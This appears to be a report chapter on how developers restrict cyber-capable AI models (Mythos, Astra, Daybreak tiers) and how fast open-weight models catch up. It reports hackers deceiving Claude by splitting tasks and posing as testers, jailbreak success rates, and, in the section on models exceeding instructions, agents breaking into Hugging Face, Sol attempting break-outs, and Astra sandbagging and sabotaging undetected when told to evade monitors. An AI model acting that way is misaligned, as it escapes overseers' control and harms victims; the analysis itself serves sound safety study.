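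## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: keeping cyber capability to vetted users

Developers sometimes restrict a model without a government order. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to a small group of partners. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to most of its paying customers but reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for people it had vetted. Both companies had already caught hackers using weaker models, so they had evidence that criminals and spies would want these.

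### What monitoring reveals

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that in mid-September it had detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

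Some outside security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own records), so nobody else could check who was responsible or how far the campaign had gone. The 80–90% figure also depends on what one counts, because choosing a victim is one decision while sorting through stolen files can take thousands of steps. Anthropic said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the hackers had to check its work.

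Anthropic published indicators for several of the cyber cases in its September 2026 report. One case involves a group it calls GTG-20006, whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. It automated much of the campaign with AI, and people stepped in mainly to improve the automation. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government body.

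Anthropic could describe the targets and the stolen data in such detail because the group's requests passed through its servers. But the group had already stolen those records when Anthropic stopped it, so monitoring only limited the harm. Anthropic also learns of some misuse from intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page.

All the cyber cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and says safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos will do for an attacker. This is encouraging, but Mythos also had far fewer users, and the report would not include hackers who escaped detection.

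### A dozen partners

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing because attackers could use the model as easily as defenders. The programme was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before similar models became common. TensorFeed, a small technology site, counted about 12 vetted partners in the $100 million programme, all with the same level of access.

People outside the programme could still benefit from it. Claw Times, another small site, cites Engadget's report that Mythos helped Mozilla find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release. The fixes made everyone who installed the update safer. But groups that maintained equally important software and had no access to Mythos, directly or through a partner, had to use weaker tools.

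A short list of partners is easy to check, but Anthropic has to decide which defenders matter most. In May, according to Claw Times, OpenAI was giving EU institutions preview access to its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Anthropic had made no similar offer for Mythos.

### Astra for paying customers

OpenAI chose to serve many more people. It decides what safeguards a model needs under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at this level.

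Some of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

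OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, some cybersecurity customers received it that day and other paying customers were to follow, but users on the free and cheapest plans would not get access. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the general version would help with defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security problems, but would not create exploits.

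Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview at all. OpenAI sold Astra widely and tried to control which of its abilities each customer could use. This let many more people use Astra for ordinary work, but it meant the safeguards had to prevent misuse by anyone willing to pay for a subscription.

### The Daybreak tiers

Vetted defenders can get more through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August, a few weeks before Astra's release. By the end of November it worked as follows:

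| Tier | Who can use it | Checks required | Cyber capability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Customers whose plan includes the model | Ordinary account checks | Secure code review, threat modelling and patching, with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, organisations and governments | Individuals: paid plan, identity check, physical security key. Organisations: review of their abilities and planned work | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but normally not on Astra |
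| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification, access controls | Fewer refusals on Astra, and use of the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red organisations | Further approval and a verified security setup | OpenAI's strongest model for finding flaws and developing exploits |

Customers cannot simply buy access to either tier. OpenAI says in its guide to Daybreak that a commercial agreement does not guarantee approval. Approved customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Daybreak is off by default, so even approved customers get the ordinary safeguards until they switch it on.

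OpenAI said in September that it would give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and then to Daybreak Blue. Nearly three months later, users with only Blue approval still had Astra's standard safeguards. Blue users could get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval.

OpenAI's rules on cyber use are stricter still for its newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes the model as available to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and through the API. By OpenAI's figures, it beat the first Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Anyone who wants it to refuse fewer cyber requests needs Daybreak Red, and the exception for Blue users in Red organisations does not apply.

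*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the model in the table's last row. OpenAI trained this version of Astra for security testing and also rates it as Critical. The model found 81 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, even though earlier AI models had already helped to harden the browser. OpenAI also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of Linux. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown.

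The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). That is about $1,300 per vulnerability, which many criminal groups could afford if OpenAI sold them access. The low price is a good argument for vetting customers. It is also an argument for soon giving access to honest maintainers, who must repair the flaws before someone else finds them.

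### How well the safeguards work

In OpenAI's test of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through was about a fifth of what it had been with Sol.

An 8.5% failure rate would still be high if the model's refusals were the only protection. Someone who made eight independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones are more likely to attract attention. The 91.5% figure describes the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also runs classifiers around the model and looks for misuse afterwards. But a skilled attacker may invent a trick that is not in OpenAI's collection.

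GPT-5.6 Sol's results on another test suggest that disguising a request can make a model much more likely to comply. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed requests for advanced work such as developing exploits. Sol completed 1.5% with all its safeguards on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removed the filters around the model, so its training alone made it refuse 98% of these requests. In the test where OpenAI used jailbreaks, Sol refused only 59%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests, but it implies that how a model responds to plain requests is a poor guide to how it will respond to disguised ones.

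In the same test, the Blue tier hardly changed the outcome, though it may help more with the everyday defensive tasks OpenAI recommends it for. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only with the Red tier, completed 95.0% of the requests.

Yet Sol, used with Blue, did best on ExploitBench under the standard limits, and it also beat GPT-5.6 Cyber on an open-ended task of finding and reporting flaws. With that generation of models, Red customers mostly gained permission to do the work. GPT-6 Cyber seems to also add ability, because OpenAI says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

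OpenAI ran all these tests itself. The Firefox results have some outside support, since Mozilla assessed the flaws and released fixes for many of them. Outsiders have no comparable check on the refusal rates.

### Legitimate work stopped

OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might slow or stop legitimate work. This could include tasks with no obvious connection to security, such as long-running agent tasks. When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops, so a company that runs Astra overnight may find the job unfinished in the morning.

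OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Both statements can be true because one concerns the model's own answers and the other includes the additional checks around it. Neither announcement says how many legitimate tasks the checks stop, so a customer can't weigh that loss against the improvement from 59% to 91.5%.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high risk. This makes sense for someone who has spent a week trying to get round the safeguards. But an automated system could also flag a professional tester as high risk, since testers too may ask about many different flaws in a short time.

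Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from several companies' most advanced models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the staff responding to the break-in were unable to use frontier models. If so, safeguards against hacking hindered the victims. Goller thought that Daybreak Blue would fix this, but a company under attack has little time to apply, so it needs approval beforehand.

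### Defenders left outside

Identity checks also create problems for users. OpenAI requires individual applicants to turn on a security setting that disables passwords and ordinary email recovery. This makes an account much harder to steal, but a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may never get back in. Researchers who work under a pseudonym would have to give it up to apply as individuals, and those under 18 would have to wait until they are old enough.

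Individuals also cannot apply for Daybreak Red, the tier intended for exploit development, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. Independent researchers therefore have no regular way to get it, even if they have found serious flaws before. OpenAI has a reason to prefer organisations, which have reputations to lose and legal departments. But an organisation can employ a careless or dishonest tester, and many capable researchers work alone.

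OpenAI also limits who may benefit from Daybreak. An approved company can use it to protect its own systems but may not build it into a product for customers or resell it. Otherwise, one approval could give access to thousands of people whom OpenAI had never checked. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, firms in its partner programme can use the models in security products and services for clients. A hospital or town council with no security team would depend on one of these firms.

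Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is strongest for work that those models can already do well. When only Astra or Mythos can do the work, refusals delay attackers as well as researchers.

### Logs and what they expose

In security work, the logs that help a provider catch misuse can be dangerous. A bank that asks Claude to examine its software may send Anthropic details of flaws it has not yet repaired, and anyone who broke into the logs would know where to attack the bank.

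Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic expected its 30-day data retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be "unpopular with customers" and to threaten its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule. Anthropic went ahead because it thought the data was essential for stopping sophisticated attacks that involve several requests.

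Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider keeps no earlier requests to compare with a customer's next one. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student or a defender, but together they might suggest an attack. Investigators also need records to work out later what a group was doing, as Anthropic did with GTG-20006.

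OpenAI intends to close this gap with Private Safety Processing, an automated check across related requests. OpenAI says that either the customer keeps the text on its own systems, or OpenAI stores it in encrypted form and the customer holds the key. Organisations must set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention.

The arrangement protects confidential text better than Anthropic's logs do, but OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversation to see whether an alarm is justified. An honest customer who wants to appeal may have to hand over the text it was trying to keep private. If a dishonest customer refuses to share anything, OpenAI has to act on the alarm alone or ignore it.

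Anthropic has since softened its rule. It plans to let companies with zero-retention contracts keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until that is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable 5 without Anthropic keeping their data, so Anthropic gives up some of the evidence it had called essential. Commercial pressure may explain part of the change, since the competitor it had worried about was offering customers more privacy.

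### Requests that look innocent

Even complete logs may not reveal an attack. Anthropic said that the GTG-1002 hackers divided their work into small tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Claude could judge each task only by what it had been told. Anthropic connected the tasks through its wider monitoring, but by then the hackers had broken into some of their targets.

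Comparing requests across accounts helps with this, as it did against distillation. But a provider can't easily compare its requests with a competitor's. A hacker could send some questions to Claude and others to an OpenAI model, and each company would see only the questions sent to it. The companies share what they learn about groups they have caught, but usually after an investigation.

Vetted access has a similar weakness. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers test other people's systems if they have permission, but a dishonest tester can lie about having it. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Cyber for actions outside the user's authorisation, but this works best when the user has described that authorisation truthfully.

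Some attackers have respectable careers. In another of Anthropic's September cases, two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group were undergraduates studying computing and communications engineering. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. Someone with that background might well pass an identity check and have a plausible reason for wanting a cyber model. With vetting, the provider would still know the user's real name and could revoke their access, which may deter some people.

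### Stolen accounts and partners

A thief can avoid the checks by using an account that has already passed them. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, used one victim's key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and never broke into its own.

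A hacker with a stolen key gets free computing, and the hacker's requests appear in the provider's records as the honest customer's, so that customer could be banned. The provider has to notice that the account's activity has changed, which is harder if the hacker's requests are mixed with a lot of normal traffic.

Individuals need physical security keys for Daybreak, which makes their logins much harder to steal. Security keys offer less protection for an API key, because a company's software must be able to use it without a person present. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore also accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. A hacker who had only the API key would fail that check, but one who controlled a computer inside the approved company might pass it.

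Attackers may also gain access to a restricted model through the developer's partners and suppliers. Anthropic describes one or more Russian-speaking criminals who broke into an AI vendor's system for evaluating models and stole its API keys for several providers. From the same infrastructure, they then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. They tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says every attempt failed. The theft of the vendor's keys still shows that protecting a restricted model depends on the security of evaluators and partners with access, as well as the developer's own.

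### When the model exceeds its instructions

Vetting customers does not help if an honest customer's model goes beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI built a test based on that incident. The test gives a model a very hard task, which the model could try to get around by breaking into the systems around it. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs, while Astra never did. GPT-6 Cyber left a forbidden service alone in 99.93% of tests, and in all of them when it was also given safety instructions.

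OpenAI watches for such behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for a customer. The monitoring includes reading the model's reasoning traces, and Astra can control what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol can. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests the model broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the company takes the trend seriously and wants ways to check a model that don't depend on its written reasoning.

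## Open-weight models since DeepSeek R1: what control remains when others can run a comparable model

OpenAI and Anthropic can vet the users of Astra and Mythos because they kept the weights, but they can't control who uses a similar model once someone else releases its weights. Outsiders waited about two years for an open model comparable to GPT-3. In 2024 OpenAI introduced models that write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the wait for an open equivalent was much shorter.

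### o1 and R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of these reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI kept the weights private and hid the model's reasoning traces. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that shows its full traces. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone use R1, alter it or train other models on its answers.

DeepSeek's paper compared R1 with the full version of o1, which OpenAI had added to its API in December. The researchers took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they found it hard to use OpenAI's API from mainland China.

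| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Programming contests (share of human contestants beaten) | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and programming contests, somewhat worse at science and much worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI, an outside group that tracks AI progress, also found the two close, scoring o1 at 142.8 and a May 2025 update of R1 at 142.2 on an index that combines many tests. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used a separate programming test and found that R1 did not fully catch up.

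*How far behind are open models?* puts the lag between the o1 preview and R1 at 4.3 months. The lag was five weeks if counted from the December version of o1, which DeepSeek used for its comparison. Both lags are far shorter than the one for GPT-4, which had no open-weight equal until Meta released the largest version of Llama 3 more than a year later.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general model it had finished a month earlier. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the formula that gave GPT-3's training compute needs the smaller number:

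6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about ten times GPT-3's total. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. The company turned V3 into R1 mainly through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check. It put the cost of this stage at $294,000.

The two sums total just under $6 million, but they leave out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. If the whole project used two to five times the computing of the final runs, as Cottier guessed for GPT-3, the bill would be $12 million to $29 million. Many companies could still afford that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis that found R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. This is presumably the cost to customers, since OpenAI has not published what it spent training o1.

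### How researchers measure the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been three months behind the best models on average since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

For each day in the later period, Epoch's researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available. They found the last day on which the best model, open or closed, was not clearly better than it, and counted the days since. The four-month figure is the average of these counts.

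Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. If they had required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the average lag would have been six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Under the stricter rule, it had passed OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025, 153.5). GPT-5 apparently led until Gemini 3 Pro came out, so K2.6 was level with the frontier of 17 November, five months earlier. Epoch's looser rule would probably count Gemini 3 Pro as matched too, which would make the lag shorter.

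Neither version counts from GPT-5's release, which is the starting point that matters to a customer OpenAI refused. Someone refused on the day GPT-5 came out, who would accept only a model that scored at least as high, would have waited more than eight months for K2.6.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models in hacking skills. For each one, AISI found the closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates.

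It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

The other kind of test used a simulated company network, where a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model from the previous September. AISI trusts these results less because it has few such networks. It also could not tell whether a model had stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.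 The networks had no defenders, so finishing the attack would not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But that April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

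### Later figures, and why they disagree

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners four months earlier, succeeded in 56. Anthropic ran the comparison and has an interest in warning about Chinese open-weight models, but the result also shows its own restricted model losing most of its advantage on this test.

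In October, Epoch's researchers estimated a longer lag using an index of several cyber tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A model can do well at one kind of attack and still be further behind across cyber tasks as a whole.

Others have measured the lag differently. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study that measured how long a hacking task would take a human expert and found open-weight models 5.7 months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counted back from each open-weight model to the first closed model that scored at least as high on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

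| What the test covers | Models or period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Nearly 7 months | AISI |
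| Cyber tasks by human working time | First half of 2026 | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| Several cyber tests combined | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

These figures do not form a trend, because each method measures the lag differently. AISI compares release dates, so its figure for GLM-5.2 will not change. Epoch averages its general figure over every day in the period, so it includes weeks when closed models improve and nobody releases a better open-weight one. The lag seems to have grown slightly in general ability and shrunk in hacking, but changes of a month or two are smaller than the differences between methods.

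The choice of test questions matters at least as much. Developers can see public benchmarks and may tune their models to do well on them, and Epoch thinks developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private tests and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a lag that looks like four months could be closer to eight. Tests may also overstate the gap, because people often test open-weight models through hosting companies, and a badly configured copy gives worse answers than the original.

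Epoch says its figure may also be too low because an index of available models leaves out the better models that leading companies sometimes have but don't sell, as with DeepMind's Gopher in 2021.

### Matching a score and matching a product

A customer who switches from Claude to an open-weight model needs it to follow instructions through hours of work, handle unusual files, respond quickly and be compatible with their existing software. Benchmarks measure little of this, because they usually consist of short, well-defined tasks with answers that a computer can check.

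R1 did well on benchmarks, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but they sell market research on the industry and should know roughly where the money went. They think GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are different because these models can do much of the programming work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By this measure, open-weight developers did not offer a real substitute until the summer of 2026, a year and a half after R1.

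The security firm Hacktron ran a test closer to its own working conditions. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini put eight models into the firm's code-review software and asked each to find 15 flaws that the makers of a small web application had already fixed. The fixes appeared after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones, but narrowly. Results from one small application are weak evidence for a general conclusion, but they were enough for Hacktron to judge whether it could switch to an open-weight model.

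### The two effects of falling costs

A developer can stay ahead of everyone else and still lose control of what its model could do last year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. The money a developer invests in computing, *i*, buys a number of operations that depends on the price of chips. Those operations produce a level of performance, *p*, that depends on how good the training methods are:

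p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h stands for the chips and f_a for the methods, and both improve over time. As they improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). The same budget also buys better performance each year, including for the richest developers (the performance effect).

The number of operations per dollar on chips used in AI has doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better methods have halved the computing needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 160-fold in four years. The actual drop was slightly larger. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

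This example assumes that language models improve at the same pace. A leading company spends $100 million on a model, and a rival has $10 million. Two years later, the cost of matching that model has fallen about 13-fold to $8 million, so the rival can afford it. But if the leader then spends another $100 million, it gets a model that would have cost about $1.3 billion at the start, and the rival can't afford to match that one.

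Epoch's estimates for real models show a similar pattern. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the general index, within the margin of error of GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, a little under a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Better methods may explain the difference, but part of it may come from distillation, since a copier's total doesn't include the compute used to train the rival's model.

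The model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders often keep their best methods secret and increase their spending faster than others, both of which widen their lead. But a lead matters little once a task has no room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody pays much extra for the best program. Much routine work for language models, such as summarising an email, may also reach the point where there is little left to improve.

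Open weights greatly strengthen the access effect, because they spare everyone else the cost of training, however high it still is.

In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could still ban anyone from Claude Opus 4.6, but this no longer did much to limit access to that level of hacking skill, because a banned user could download GLM-5.2, which performed about as well on AISI's short tests. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was far more capable and still limited to a few partners, so that restriction held back an ability that no downloadable model offered. CAISI, the US federal centre that tests AI models, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest American models.

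### What it takes to run a trillion parameters

Open weights are free to download, but a large model needs expensive hardware. Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters, about as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2, and that each takes up four bits:

1 trillion × 4 bits = 4 trillion bits = 500 billion bytes = 500 gigabytes

The model's 500 gigabytes of weights need at least seven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each (500 ÷ 80 = 6.25), and the model also needs working memory for the text it reads and writes. A user would probably rent a server with eight, which leaves 140 gigabytes for that working memory. At Google's 2022 list price of $2.93 an hour per processor, the server would cost about $560 a day.

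Storing each parameter in four bits somewhat reduces accuracy, because developers often use 16 bits during training and round the numbers off later. At 16 bits, the same model would need 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or 25 processors. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as V3 does, need fewer calculations but no less memory, because the next token may require different parameters.

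A company with constant work for the server can easily justify paying $560 a day, but someone with 20 questions can't. Most small users therefore go to a hosting company, which runs the model for many customers at once and charges each for the tokens they use. The prices can be very low. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

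### Hosting companies as a second control point

A company that hosts an open-weight model receives its customers' requests, just as OpenAI does. It can check who its customers are, set terms, run classifiers, keep logs and close accounts. Someone who lacks the money or skill to run a server still has to go through a host, which may be stricter than the model's developer would have been.

But a host controls only its own copy. When OpenAI cut off Jason Rohrer, he had to move his chatbots to weaker models because nobody else could supply GPT-3. With an open-weight model, a customer turned away by one host can get the same model from another. Epoch's records show that it tested Chinese models through the hosts Fireworks, Together and Chutes, as well as through the developers' own services. Competition also discourages hosts from monitoring use closely. People who run private benchmarks choose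 hosts that promise not to retain data, because they don't want their questions to leak, and the same promise would appeal to someone planning a crime.

A government could pressure hosts, as the US government did with Anthropic in June 2026. It would have to pressure all the important ones, including those in other countries, and even then anyone could rent eight processors and run the model privately. The company that owns the processors might check who is renting them, but it would not normally see the questions put to the model. These measures would inconvenience casual users but do much less against a criminal group with some technical staff and a few thousand dollars.

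The hardware barrier also falls. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Users can then run a comparable model without a hosting provider or a rented server.

### Safeguards after release

AISI says that people who have a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. If the developer finds a weakness after release, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch.

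Recent open-weight models have been released without strong safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers easily got past these refusals. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI met no resistance from Kimi K3 when they asked it to develop attacks.

Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. According to Kumari, the researchers also altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused less while keeping most of its normal ability. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, so its choice of tests calls for some caution, but the government testers found much the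 same with other Chinese models.

Many users are drawn to open-weight models because the developer lacks control over them. As AISI notes, users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it never changing. A researcher who had built a study on an open-weight model in 2023 would not have had to ask for its return, as Codex users did.

### What a few months are worth

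If comparable open-weight models arrive within four to eight months, a developer that restricts its newest model mostly just delays others' access to similar capabilities. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit the harm depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use it. Defenders with early access to a strong model could find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where defence could be much harder than attack even with the better model.

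Project Glasswing is the best evidence for using the delay this way. Fasano and colleagues say its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws that day.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period between Mozilla publishing a fix for its Firefox browser and users receiving it. In their experiments, GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from published fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A defender with a head start can therefore make things worse for a while by publishing many fixes and delivering them slowly. The months of delay are more useful if software companies also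 deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the delay mattered so much. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he recalls arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and he saw little public sign of harm. He expected more attacks, but as a faster version of existing trends rather than a sudden disaster.

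Within weeks, so many critical vulnerabilities came to light that people called the month "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his argument, but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. The disclosures don't settle the matter, because defenders report flaws too. A surge may mean that more people are fixing software, and Lambert does not show how much of it came from open-weight models. A month is also a short time to judge by, since many victims learn of a break-in long afterwards.

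The delay has drawbacks for honest users. Pedhapati and colleagues complain that closed models sometimes refuse security work outright, and sometimes do it badly without telling the user why. They object more to the poor work, because a firm that knows a model will refuse can choose another. They also worry that a government may suddenly restrict a model they rely on, as happened to Fable 5. These complaints come from a company that sells security testing, but the break-in at Hugging Face gives them some support, because staff there reportedly could not use frontier models to respond. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the staff used GLM-5.2 to help defend the company.

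Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that tools which stop one attack can protect against millions of others. In the same article, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about the organisations they have in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who can set up an open-weight model in an emergency. A hospital mostly has to wait for its suppliers, so it gains more from a delay that gives them time to repair their products.

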